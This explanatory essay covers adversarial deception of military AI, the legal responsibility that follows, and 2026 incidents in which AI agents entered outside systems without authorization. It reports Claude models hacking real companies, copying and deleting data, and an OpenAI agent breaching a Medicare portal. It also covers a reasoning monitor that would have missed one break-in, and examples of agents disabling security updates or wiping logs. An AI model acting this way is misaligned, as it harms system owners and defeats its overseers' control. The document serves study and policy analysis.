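Simple methods like these may work better than sophisticated ones. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US research organization RAND in 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues studied whether an enemy could hide a valuable object from American AI. They limited the term "adversarial attacks" to changes calculated by analyzing a neural network. By that definition, tires on a wing are "nonadversarial" even if a crew put them there to fool a missile.

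The researchers first attacked a small image classifier on a computer. It labeled 73 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 8 percent when the attacker had a complete copy of the model, and to 18 percent when the attacker had to guess its design and collect separate training data. Stealing the model therefore helped the attacker less than one might expect, although the researchers warned that results would vary from case to case.

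They then attached printed adversarial patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 meters). Digitally added patches had reduced detection almost to zero. The printed ones interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that at realistic surveillance distances an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields, which would be practical only for objects that rarely move.

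This makes the painted convoy in the CSET brief's school-bus scenario less plausible. It is less relevant to the painted buses, because Zhang and colleagues left decoys and false alarms for future work.

They also calculated that even a patch that worked in 99 percent of frames wouldn't hide a moving vehicle. In video at 30 frames a second, the detector would still spot it once every 3.3 seconds on average. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But consecutive frames look almost the same, so a patch that fools the detector in one frame may well fool it for much longer.

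For radar, the researchers simulated foot-wide metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots and can obscure a vehicle. The detector's precision score fell from 57 to 32 percent, then recovered to 56 percent after the detector was retrained on images containing reflectors. The reflectors are also a poor way to hide a vehicle because the bright spots would attract an analyst's attention.

The sound experiments were the clearest comparison between simple and sophisticated methods. The researchers tested a program that identifies speakers of Mandarin Chinese:

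| Change to the recording | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated adversarial attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the calculated attack, because its inventors designed it to fool transcription programs. But static and weak signals also occur naturally. When the researchers sent recordings over a real radio link, the noise made even the unaltered ones too poor to transcribe automatically. An analyst who received such a recording couldn't assume an enemy had tampered with it.

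Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, since cheaper methods often work better. They recommended combining different sensors, because a printed patch doesn't fool radar. To learn how such combinations fail, they studied the public investigation of a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her movements each time. Two of the car's three types of sensor failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed.

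### Attack, sensor limit or poor training data

The RAND researchers compared AI with the electronic warfare of the Second World War, when the Allies and the Axis repeatedly defeated each other's radio and radar systems. The advantage went to the side that was quicker to recognize that the enemy had defeated a system, withdraw it and field a replacement. Zhang and colleagues estimated that engineers would need days to weeks to develop a fix for an attack on AI, and could then install it as a software update within hours. The time needed to notice the attack was unpredictable and depended partly on luck.

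Correct classification matters because analysts who blame the camera for missing a hidden launcher may wait for a better camera while the enemy keeps using the same trick. This is a particular risk with camouflage, which produces no alert to investigate when it works, whereas a destroyed decoy leaves wreckage that may reveal the deception. The Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive lists decoys among the causes of failure, so a missile that destroys a fake tank probably counts as a failure under the directive, even though it hit what it aimed at.

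Armed forces publish little about the decoys that fool them, so outsiders can't tell how they usually classify these failures. In his public explanation of the Rēzekne strike, Kairišs combined two classifications, blaming Russian electronic warfare for the drones' change of course but also saying that the AI tools used in drones are "not yet sufficiently developed".

The Jeep experiment shows how hard it would be to tell an attack from an accident by the output alone. One of the three detectors often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. It had been trained on satellite pictures of cities and suburbs, but the researchers were filming in a desert. An analyst who saw only the footage with the patch might have blamed the enemy for an error that came from the training data. The researchers could separate the causes because they had filmed the Jeep with and without the patch.

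Analysts looking at a Russian bomber could do something similar by editing the tires out of the image and running the model again. If the model then recognized the bomber, the tires had caused the error. The test still wouldn't show why the crew put them there. Another explanation, suggested in 2023, was that the tires protected the aircraft against small drones. In that case the crew would have fooled the image recognition by accident, but engineers would still need to add pictures of tire-covered bombers to the training data.

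## Legal responsibility and crisis misreading when a weapon is deceived

Engineers can often repair a classifier without knowing anyone's motive, but courts and foreign governments usually have to ask what people intended. If an enemy deceives an AI-supported weapon into killing civilians, the side that fired can blame the enemy, who can reply that they never fired. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, warns that if the law is unclear, both sides may deny being the attacker and fail to take the precautions that protect civilians.

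"Attack" has a narrower meaning in the law of war than in security writing. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty protecting victims of wars between states, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary. Insurgents who paint a truck to hide it from a drone have attacked the classifier in NIST's sense, but they probably haven't carried out an attack in the legal sense. Anyone who carries one out must check that the target is military, take feasible steps to spare civilians, and hold back if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

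### When a deception becomes an attack

Deceiving an enemy is usually a lawful ruse. Armies have long used smoke against laser-guided bombs and false reports against enemy commanders, and Kwik places many tricks against AI in the same tradition. If an enemy's deception makes a bomb miss, the side that dropped it is still the attacker and must still take precautions to protect civilians.

A sticker or a corrupted dataset isn't violent in itself. Neither is the code in a cyber operation, so lawyers have come to look at the consequences instead. Under the test in the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, an operation is an attack if death, injury or damage to objects is a foreseeable result. Kwik applies similar reasoning to the deception of AI and distinguishes five aims:

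| What the deceiver wants | Example | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon fires on its own side | Poisoned data make a tank treat friendly tanks as hostile | Yes |
| The weapon hits civilians | Villagers carry figurines that sentry guns recognize as rifles | Yes |
| The weapon wastes its fire on anything else | Patterns make a drone detect tanks that aren't there | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
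| The weapon makes more mistakes of any kind | Poisoned data lower its general accuracy | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| The weapon overlooks the deceiver's forces | A pattern on uniforms hides soldiers | Usually not |

In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik describes a fictional case in which an occupying army's guns shoot dozens of villagers carrying turtle figurines that the enemy handed out at the market. The army then withdraws the guns, as the enemy may have hoped. The case is based on a real experiment in which MIT researchers 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labeled "rifle" from almost any angle.

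Whether harm is foreseeable depends largely on how much the deceiver controls. Someone who poisons a model to make it more aggressive may not know where or when its owner will use it, and Kwik thinks it unreasonable to expect that person to estimate civilian deaths in advance. Backdoors are the most likely to count as attacks because the attacker decides when to show the trigger. Drone swarms are harder to judge because the owner and the deceiver may both be unable to predict how the swarm will react to a false message.

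A deceiver who isn't legally an attacker still has duties. Both sides must take constant care to spare civilians, so neither may use a trick that will obviously cause a weapon to attack people in a crowded street. But a deceiver who isn't legally an attacker doesn't have to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage.

The Oslo Manual, a 2020 study of the law of armed conflict, uses a different test. It would treat hackers as attackers if they direct a weapon at targets of their choice, or if they intend it to strike civilians or strike indiscriminately. If the hackers only foresee that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the attacker's duties appear to stay with the weapon's owner. Kwik would transfer those duties to the deceiver in that case too, because even a careful owner may be unable to detect the deception before it works. This is persuasive when the deceiver controls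 the place and time, since only the person handing out the turtles can keep them away from a busy market.

### The painted school buses

Under Kwik's framework, the insurgents who painted school buses to fool Elendil, the targeting program in the CSET brief, probably carried out an attack whatever their intent. If they wanted to kill the children on the buses, they used Elendil to attack civilians, which may be a war crime. If they only wanted to draw fire away from their convoy, the harm was still foreseeable, because they knew what Elendil was for and could expect the buses to be full by morning. Believing the buses were empty wouldn't change this conclusion, since damage to property also counts as violence.

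The Oslo experts would probably agree with Kwik, because the insurgents chose which vehicles Elendil would mark. They would be more likely to disagree if the insurgents had scattered patterns around town and left the errors to chance.

Protocol I covers wars between states, and the United States hasn't ratified it, so a court judging insurgents and the US Air Force would have to rely mainly on customary law, which includes similar duties.

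The convoy's camouflage paint is easier to defend, but would be more troubling if it had made Elendil label the trucks as Red Cross vehicles. Faking protected status to betray an enemy's trust is perfidy, which is illegal. Kwik tentatively takes the rule to refer to deceiving a person, so fooling a fully autonomous weapon wouldn't be perfidy, but fooling an operator through the software might be. *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Kwik and Wiese, 2025) has since raised the possibility that an AI system could learn this kind of abuse by itself.

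None of this clears the Air Force, because one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to civilians. The deploying side must make its systems resistant to deception, monitor them, and intervene when they start to endanger civilians, although Kwik limits that side's responsibility to deceptions that are foreseeable and identifiable. Commanders may trust their armed forces' legal review of a weapon, but they must watch for signs of tampering. The insurgents' theft of Elendil's code was such a sign if the Air Force knew about it.

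It is harder to say who attacked because human analysts order the strikes. Kwik's simplest cases involve weapons that fire by themselves. Kwik lists chat-based systems that only advise a human as an open problem, because the human's decision comes between the deception and the harm. Elendil has no chat interface, but it too only raises alerts. Analysts who order a missile strike on a bus have attacked it in the ordinary legal sense. Whether their mistake was reasonable depends on what the imagery showed and how much time they had. Both sides probably attacked, the insurgents by steering the strikes towards the buses and the Air Force by ordering them.

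### Arguments for holding the deploying state responsible

Other writers put more of the burden on the state that uses the weapon. William Boothby, a legal scholar whom Kwik cites, argues that states must do everything feasible to keep weapons robust against known kinds of interference that would make them indiscriminate. He also compares some countermeasures to a parry in fencing. A defender who deflects a missile without choosing where it lands hasn't taken it over as a weapon, so the side that launched it keeps the attacker's duties. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the UNIDIR report on data problems, likewise expects the deploying side to take all feasible measures against harm from adversarial data.

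Opinio Juris' *Responsible Deployments of Militarised AI* (2024) supports this view by asking whether armed forces can meet their obligations with a weapon in a particular environment, not whether the weapon itself can comply with the law. An enemy known to paint vehicles is part of that environment. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that errors by autonomous weapon systems (AWS) are likely to come from a chain of human and machine mistakes, so accountability should cover the whole system of people and technology. In the case of the buses, that would include the contractor's poor security and the analysts' haste as well as Elendil's labels.

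The deploying state is also the easiest party to investigate. It chose and tested the weapon and has the records, while the deceivers may be unknown and can remove the pattern they used afterwards. Kwik accepts that evidence of a deceiver's state of mind will often be missing, secret or disguised. Investigators can infer something about that state of mind from the method, since someone who used a backdoor to control exactly when and how a weapon failed almost certainly wanted the result.

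Kwik replies that civilians gain little if the law requires precautions only from the side that can't see the deception coming. Kwik also intends the framework mainly to guide commanders acting in good faith before they use a deception, so the difficulty of proving things afterwards weakens it less.

But a state that can shift responsibility by showing that someone fooled its weapon has less reason to build weapons that are hard to fool. It may also have less reason to look for weaknesses, since it is responsible only for deceptions it could have identified. Kwik partly addresses this by arguing that a state that recklessly approves a model built on unsafe data is more likely to have violated its duties than one whose weapon is fooled by a very sophisticated enemy.

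Some of these questions may soon get a more authoritative answer. Kwik is helping to draft a manual on the international law that applies to AI in warfare, a project that runs from 2025 to 2027 according to the Völkerrechtsblog page *Jonathan Kwik*.

### Compensation without fault

In *War Torts* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes making states pay without proof that anyone was to blame, which would avoid much of this dispute. She points out that war crimes generally require intent or recklessness, so no one can be convicted if an autonomous weapon kills civilians and nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Commanders can be liable for crimes their subordinates commit, but this doesn't cover autonomous weapons because a machine can't commit a crime.

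Crootof's solution is strict liability, a rule from tort law, which covers compensation for injuries. Under this rule, whoever carries out a dangerous activity pays for the injuries it causes, however careful they were. A negligence rule would require victims to prove that a particular programmer, manufacturer or officer was careless. It would also let a state avoid paying if it had used the weapon carefully, even if it had no good reason to use the weapon at all.

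Crootof briefly gives hacking and spoofing as further reasons for strict liability, because states that had to pay for the results would either improve their security or use fewer such weapons. Crootof allows a defense if the victims knowingly took an unreasonable risk, but doesn't mention one for states whose weapons were deceived. Crootof also notes that US lawmakers were then discussing whether a car's vulnerability to hacking is a safety defect, which would make its manufacturer strictly liable for the crashes. On that approach, the manufacturer couldn't use an attack as an excuse, because the attack would be evidence of a defect.

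The 2016 proposal might not cover the school buses, because it concerns weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves. A later article, also called *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), extends the idea to lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict that harm civilians. The children's families would receive compensation even if the analysts had made a reasonable and lawful mistake. International law currently gives such families no individual remedy. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) compares ways to organize the payments, including tribunals, claims commissions and victims' funds.

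Scharf and Bazzy (2026) note in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* that some commentators favor strict liability. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) propose in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that states compensate any civilian harmed by their military operations. They base the proposal on a US program from the Second World War era that covers civilian contractors injured by the hazards of war.

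A supporter of Kwik's framework could object that compensation comes too late to keep painted buses off the road. An enemy might even provoke more of these strikes if the other side had to pay for each one. The first objection can be answered under Crootof's proposal, because war torts would exist alongside war crimes and prosecutors could still charge the insurgents. The second is harder to answer, although a state whose drone kills children already suffers political damage that an enemy can exploit, and compensation might reduce that damage.

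The two proposals are compatible because Kwik is mainly concerned with who must take precautions before the harm, and Crootof with who compensates the victims afterwards. A state could accept that the insurgents attacked the buses and still pay the families.

### How a rival government reads the strike

A foreign government can't wait for a court when it thinks it may be under attack. Suppose two nuclear powers are in a border dispute, and one's drone destroys a bus carrying the other's border guards. The guards' government has to judge whether its rival ordered the strike, the drone made a mistake, or a third party deceived the drone.

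CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, describes another possibility, that an autonomous system can follow its programming correctly and still do something its commander wouldn't have wanted. Human soldiers can act on an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but Horowitz and Scharre thought the machines of the time could not. AI models have since become much better at interpreting broad instructions, but the guards' government still wouldn't know what instructions the drone had received or how it had interpreted them.

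James Johnson's *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) revives a Cold War term for a nuclear war that a third party provokes between two other powers. No such war has happened, but Johnson thinks digital technology makes one more plausible. In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a summary of the argument for the Modern War Institute, Johnson imagines a group that attacks two states at once and convinces each that the other is responsible. Leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about a rival, so they may not investigate carefully before they retaliate.

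Johnson's evidence consists mostly of fictional scenarios about false information, such as fake videos of generals planning a first strike. The real examples are milder. In 2016, a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defense minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defense ministry said the report was false, and the danger passed. A government couldn't dismiss a strike by a deceived drone this way, because the deaths would be real.

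### What the evidence can change

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Here, "attack" means that the drone's owner ordered the strike on the guards, and the alternative covers both mistakes and deception by a third party:

odds of attack afterwards = odds of attack beforehand × L

L is the probability of seeing the evidence if there was an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if there wasn't. In a hypothetical example, the guards' government thinks such a strike has a 10 percent chance of being an attack in calm times and a 60 percent chance in a crisis.

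| Evidence | Belief in attack, calm times | Belief in attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fits attack and the alternative equally well (L = 1) | 10% | 60% |
| Four times likelier under attack (L = 4) | 31% | 86% |
| Four times likelier under the alternative (L = ¼) | 3% | 27% |

For example, a 60 percent chance is odds of 3 to 2. Multiplying the odds by four gives 12 to 2, or about 86 percent.

A wrecked bus and a radar track of the drone may look the same whether or not the strike was deliberate, so they shouldn't change the government's belief about whether it was. So if the government retaliates whenever a deliberate attack seems more likely than not, the same evidence will lead it to retaliate in a crisis, when it already suspects an attack, and to hold back in calm times.

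The higher starting belief can be rational, since states may be more likely to attack during a crisis. Leaders err when they count the tension twice, first in their starting belief and again when they interpret ambiguous evidence as hostile. Johnson warns that people under pressure tend to see what they expect to see.

The drone's logs could provide better evidence by showing what its camera recorded, which label the classifier chose, and what the operator ordered. Davit Khachatryan argues that armed forces need tamper-resistant records of every input and decision so that they can reconstruct failures. Tamper resistance would also make the logs more convincing to a rival.

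Suppose the drone's owner hands over a log showing that the classifier mistook the bus for a military target, and that the owner would always do this if the strike wasn't an attack. If the guards' government thinks its rival would successfully forge such a log after half of all attacks, L is ½ and the crisis belief falls only from 60 to 43 percent. If it thinks forgery would succeed after one attack in 20, the belief falls to 7 percent.

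Even a genuine log may not show whether the misclassification was an accident or was caused by a third party. Testing for a third party's involvement requires running the classifier on the imagery with and without a suspicious pattern, such as the tires on the Russian bombers. The owner may refuse to share the classifier because the rival could use it to design patterns of its own.

The log also has to arrive before the guards' government retaliates. Horowitz and Scharre recommend confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification and information sharing that states take to build trust and avoid accidental war. They mention the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which the two navies exchanged information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés. A similar agreement on drones could settle in advance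 whom to contact and which records to hand over. Habits matter here too, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that psychology and organizational behavior will do more than the technology to shape how people use AI and the nuclear risks that result.

### Why a state may misreport the cause

A government that knows the cause of a strike may still have reasons to misreport it. Lawfare points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. A state that ordered a strike can call it a malfunction to avoid retaliation, and the victims' government may pretend to believe this because it doesn't want a war.

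States can benefit from misreporting the cause of a failure. A state whose poorly tested drone killed civilians can blame enemy deception, and the victims' government can call the accident an attack to win support from allies. A state whose drone really was deceived may prefer to report a malfunction, since the enemy would learn from an admission that its adversarial pattern works.

States may find it easier to acknowledge an accident if they can pay compensation without admitting guilt. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system mislabeled the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorized it to fire despite data suggesting that the plane was no threat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but never admitted fault. Crootof suggests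 that states may object less to paying than to accepting moral blame, and might welcome a clear legal distinction between the two.

The settlement between Russia and Azerbaijan over Flight 8243 similarly provided compensation and described the cause as unintended. Under such an agreement, a state could order a strike, pay the families and have the strike recorded as an accident. Compensation agreements would therefore work better if they also required the state to hand over the weapon's logs.

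## From AI safety institutes to AI security institutes, and the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Military rules, courts and foreign governments mostly classify a failure by what some person intended. That is hard to do for a series of break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks on a computer, had entered outside systems that nobody had told them to enter. Although no human hacker was involved, most people would call what happened to the owners of those systems a hack.

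Several governments set up AI safety institutes to study the risks of the most capable models. By 2026, the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, which left it unclear whether they still dealt with failures that involved no attacker.

### The British institute

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave examples of serious risks that all involved people using AI to do harm, such as developing chemical weapons, carrying out cyber-attacks or committing fraud. Kyle (2025) gave the same examples in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The government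 also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That is only partly right, because when the government launched the institute in November 2023, it described risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a loss of human control over AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the 2025 announcement a significant departure from the original mandate.

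Ten days after the announcement, Kyle said in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that other parts of the technology department would handle bias and discrimination. He also cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and described the institute as critical to dealing with these risks. Unintended misbehavior therefore stayed in the institute's remit, although the first announcement had not mentioned it.

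The institute's later work is better evidence than either statement. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported in August 2026 that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions on the live internet that the testers had not authorized during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Cybersecurity is a typical subject for a security institute, but this report concerned the model's own unauthorized behavior.

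### The American center

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained part of NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the center and uses the word "safety" only in the old name. The center was to write security guidelines, make voluntary testing agreements with companies, compare American and foreign systems, and work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on evaluations. It was also supposed to oppose foreign regulation of American technology that the department considered unnecessary.

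The remaining task was to look for security weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor in a Chinese model clearly falls under this task. No task mentions an American model that, without anyone having planned it, deceives its users or escapes from a test. The center could still study such a model as a possible risk to national security, but the department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

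The emphasis on malicious behavior is also hard to apply in practice because a badly trained model can look like a sabotaged one, as the TrojAI testers found. A center that searches foreign models for backdoors will probably also find ordinary faults, and will have to decide whether to describe them as hostile.

Outsiders disagreed about what the new name meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) thought it marked a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Both wrote within weeks of the announcement, when they had little more than the name and the task list to go on.

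*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Fall resigned as the center's director in July 2026 after three months, and that NIST's director took over temporarily. By November the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described the center as "tiny", without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

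| | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Gained a criminal misuse team | Lost its director in July 2026 |
| Evaluations | Continued, and one exposed unauthorized behavior by a model | Assigned to focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Published work | Reported the unauthorized behavior in August 2026 | Had stopped by November 2026 |

The British institute did not ignore unintended misbehavior in at least one important case, despite what its new name might suggest. Whether the American center ignores it is harder to check because the center has stopped publishing. The 2025 renaming may have had nothing to do with that, since the lack of a permanent leader or the new relationship with the White House could also explain it.

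The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to develop a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity and a security framework for companies that sell it AI. The policy must cover threats such as model tampering, jailbreaks, attacks through suppliers, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. These provisions are mostly about adversaries, so a contractor could satisfy them with a tamper-proof model that still pursues the wrong objective. Other parts of the act are broader. One creates a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models.

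### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems. Each happened during an exercise, built by the same outside partner, in which the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional organization's computer. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

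| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it recognized that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

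Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and called them closer to operational failures. The models had kept describing the internet as a simulation, so the obvious explanation was that a testing mistake had connected them to the real internet and they had carried on with the exercise in good faith. On that account, the break-ins were accidents.

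In September, Anthropic changed its mind and attributed the break-ins to misalignment, meaning that the models' behavior differed from what their makers wanted. It identified two faults, biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

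The new classification rests partly on experiments. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence it saw, and watched whether it acted differently. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model had originally stopped by itself, but it continued in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

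Like the RAND researchers' films of a Jeep with and without a printed patch, these experiments show which evidence the behavior depends on. An investigator does not have to decide what the model "really" believed, but only someone who has the model and the records can run them.

The two classifications call for different repairs. If the cause was operational, Anthropic needed to isolate its tests from the internet, and it believes this alone would have prevented all four cases. If the cause was misalignment, it also needed to change how it trains and tests its models, because the next model might behave the same way where isolation fails. The case the British institute reported points towards misalignment, because its testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. A setup mistake can't explain what the model did with that access, although Anthropic had not yet assessed the case when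 it published its September findings.

The models are harder to repair than the test network. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after describing their surroundings as simulated. That description was correct in this case, so the figures may not predict their behavior on the real internet. One kind of monitoring program, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it concluded from the reasoning that the targets weren't real.

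None of the four models pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. The break-ins would probably count as unintentional failures under the Microsoft and Harvard list, because one of its entries covers a system that damages its surroundings while pursuing its goal. NIST's attack terms don't cover the break-ins unless the model itself can count as the adversary.

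Anthropic notified the affected organizations and arranged an outside investigation by METR, a private research organization that tests AI models. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to records and employees, who may share confidential information. In the Australian case, the government ran the review.

### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health program, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

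Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything, so this case is clearer than the Claude break-ins, where hacking was the assigned task. The organizations involved still described it differently.

| Document | Label | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's email to Services Australia, September 10 | "Security vulnerability" | A weakness in the portal |
| Australian terms of reference, September 24 | "Mis-aligned activity" that resulted in "a cyber incident" | The model's behavior and its effect |
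| OpenAI's apology, September 28 | "A new kind of cyber incident" | The event as a whole |

All three labels are accurate, because the portal had a weakness, the agent did something its makers didn't want, and the result was an intrusion. If failures are classified by the direction of the harm, the incident that morning was a safety failure for OpenAI and a security failure for Services Australia.

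The first label didn't make clear who needed to know about the breach. OpenAI had recorded it internally by August 12, but waited almost a month before emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia noticed the message about 36 hours later, handled it as a report of a possible vulnerability, and confirmed the weakness within five days. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only after nine days. The wording wasn't the only cause of the delay, but a report about a weak server doesn't obviously need to go to an institute that studies AI behavior.

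The Australian institute had kept "safety" in its name. It received no early warning, although the Attorney-General's Department says the institute's work includes tests of the most capable models and research partnerships on alignment.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) then led a review with the cyber coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered reports of both cyber incidents and AI safety incidents related to cybersecurity. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* provides unusually direct evidence that classification affects a response. It found that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious cyber activity, but they weren't designed to identify an incident like this. Because officials were unsure how new the incident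 was, they didn't consider its wider implications early enough.

The department recommended that the government consider compulsory AI safety reports with deadlines, covering misaligned behavior as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. Under such a rule, a company would not have to decide which kind of event it had. The rule would also need to cover failed attempts, because a safety investigator would want to know about a near miss even if a security team saw no breach. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider the incident at the Institute of Health and Welfare serious enough to disclose, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". But the agent had tried to get non-public data there before it turned to Medicare.

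In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and offered to help develop ways of handling "AI cyber behaviour, whether malicious or unintentional". It also replaced agents' live internet access in the research environments concerned with stored copies of web pages. This is an ordinary containment measure that works whatever the reason for the agent's behavior.

Criminal law was harder to adapt. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. He didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law. One recommendation was a new offense for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company failed to take reasonable steps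 to prevent. A prosecutor would not have to prove what the agent intended, or that anyone at the company wanted the break-in. But the offense would still require fault, unlike the strict liability that Crootof proposed for autonomous weapons.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The AI Safety Institute would independently assess models, so the incident, which began with a tip about a weak server, may expand the institute's work.

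### A joint category at the cyber agencies

Some security agencies had already addressed unintended misbehavior and attacks together before the breach became public. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published a guide to AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate is an intelligence and cybersecurity agency in the country's defense portfolio, and the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon.

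The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) uses the category "behaviour risks" for ways agents may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable. The category includes misaligned goals, deception and unpredictable abilities, as well as attacks such as data poisoning, adversarial examples and prompt injection. In one example, an agent told to keep a computer running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts. In another, a malicious insider asks an agent to install an update and "clean up" the security logs, and it does both. The first case is a specification failure and in the second the agent obeys an attacker, but strictly limiting what the agent may change would help in both.

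The guide also describes failures in which an accident leads to an attack. A small coordination fault makes several agents repeat their work until they overload the system. One agent then produces false information, others accept it, and an agent in the weakened system selects a malicious tool. Investigators who had to classify the whole chain as either an accident or an attack would leave out half of the explanation.

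In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the category to a real event with no attacker. It was responding to news that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The directorate attributed this to misaligned goals and unintended behavior, and advised people to let agents do only low-risk tasks and to approve the agents' actions.

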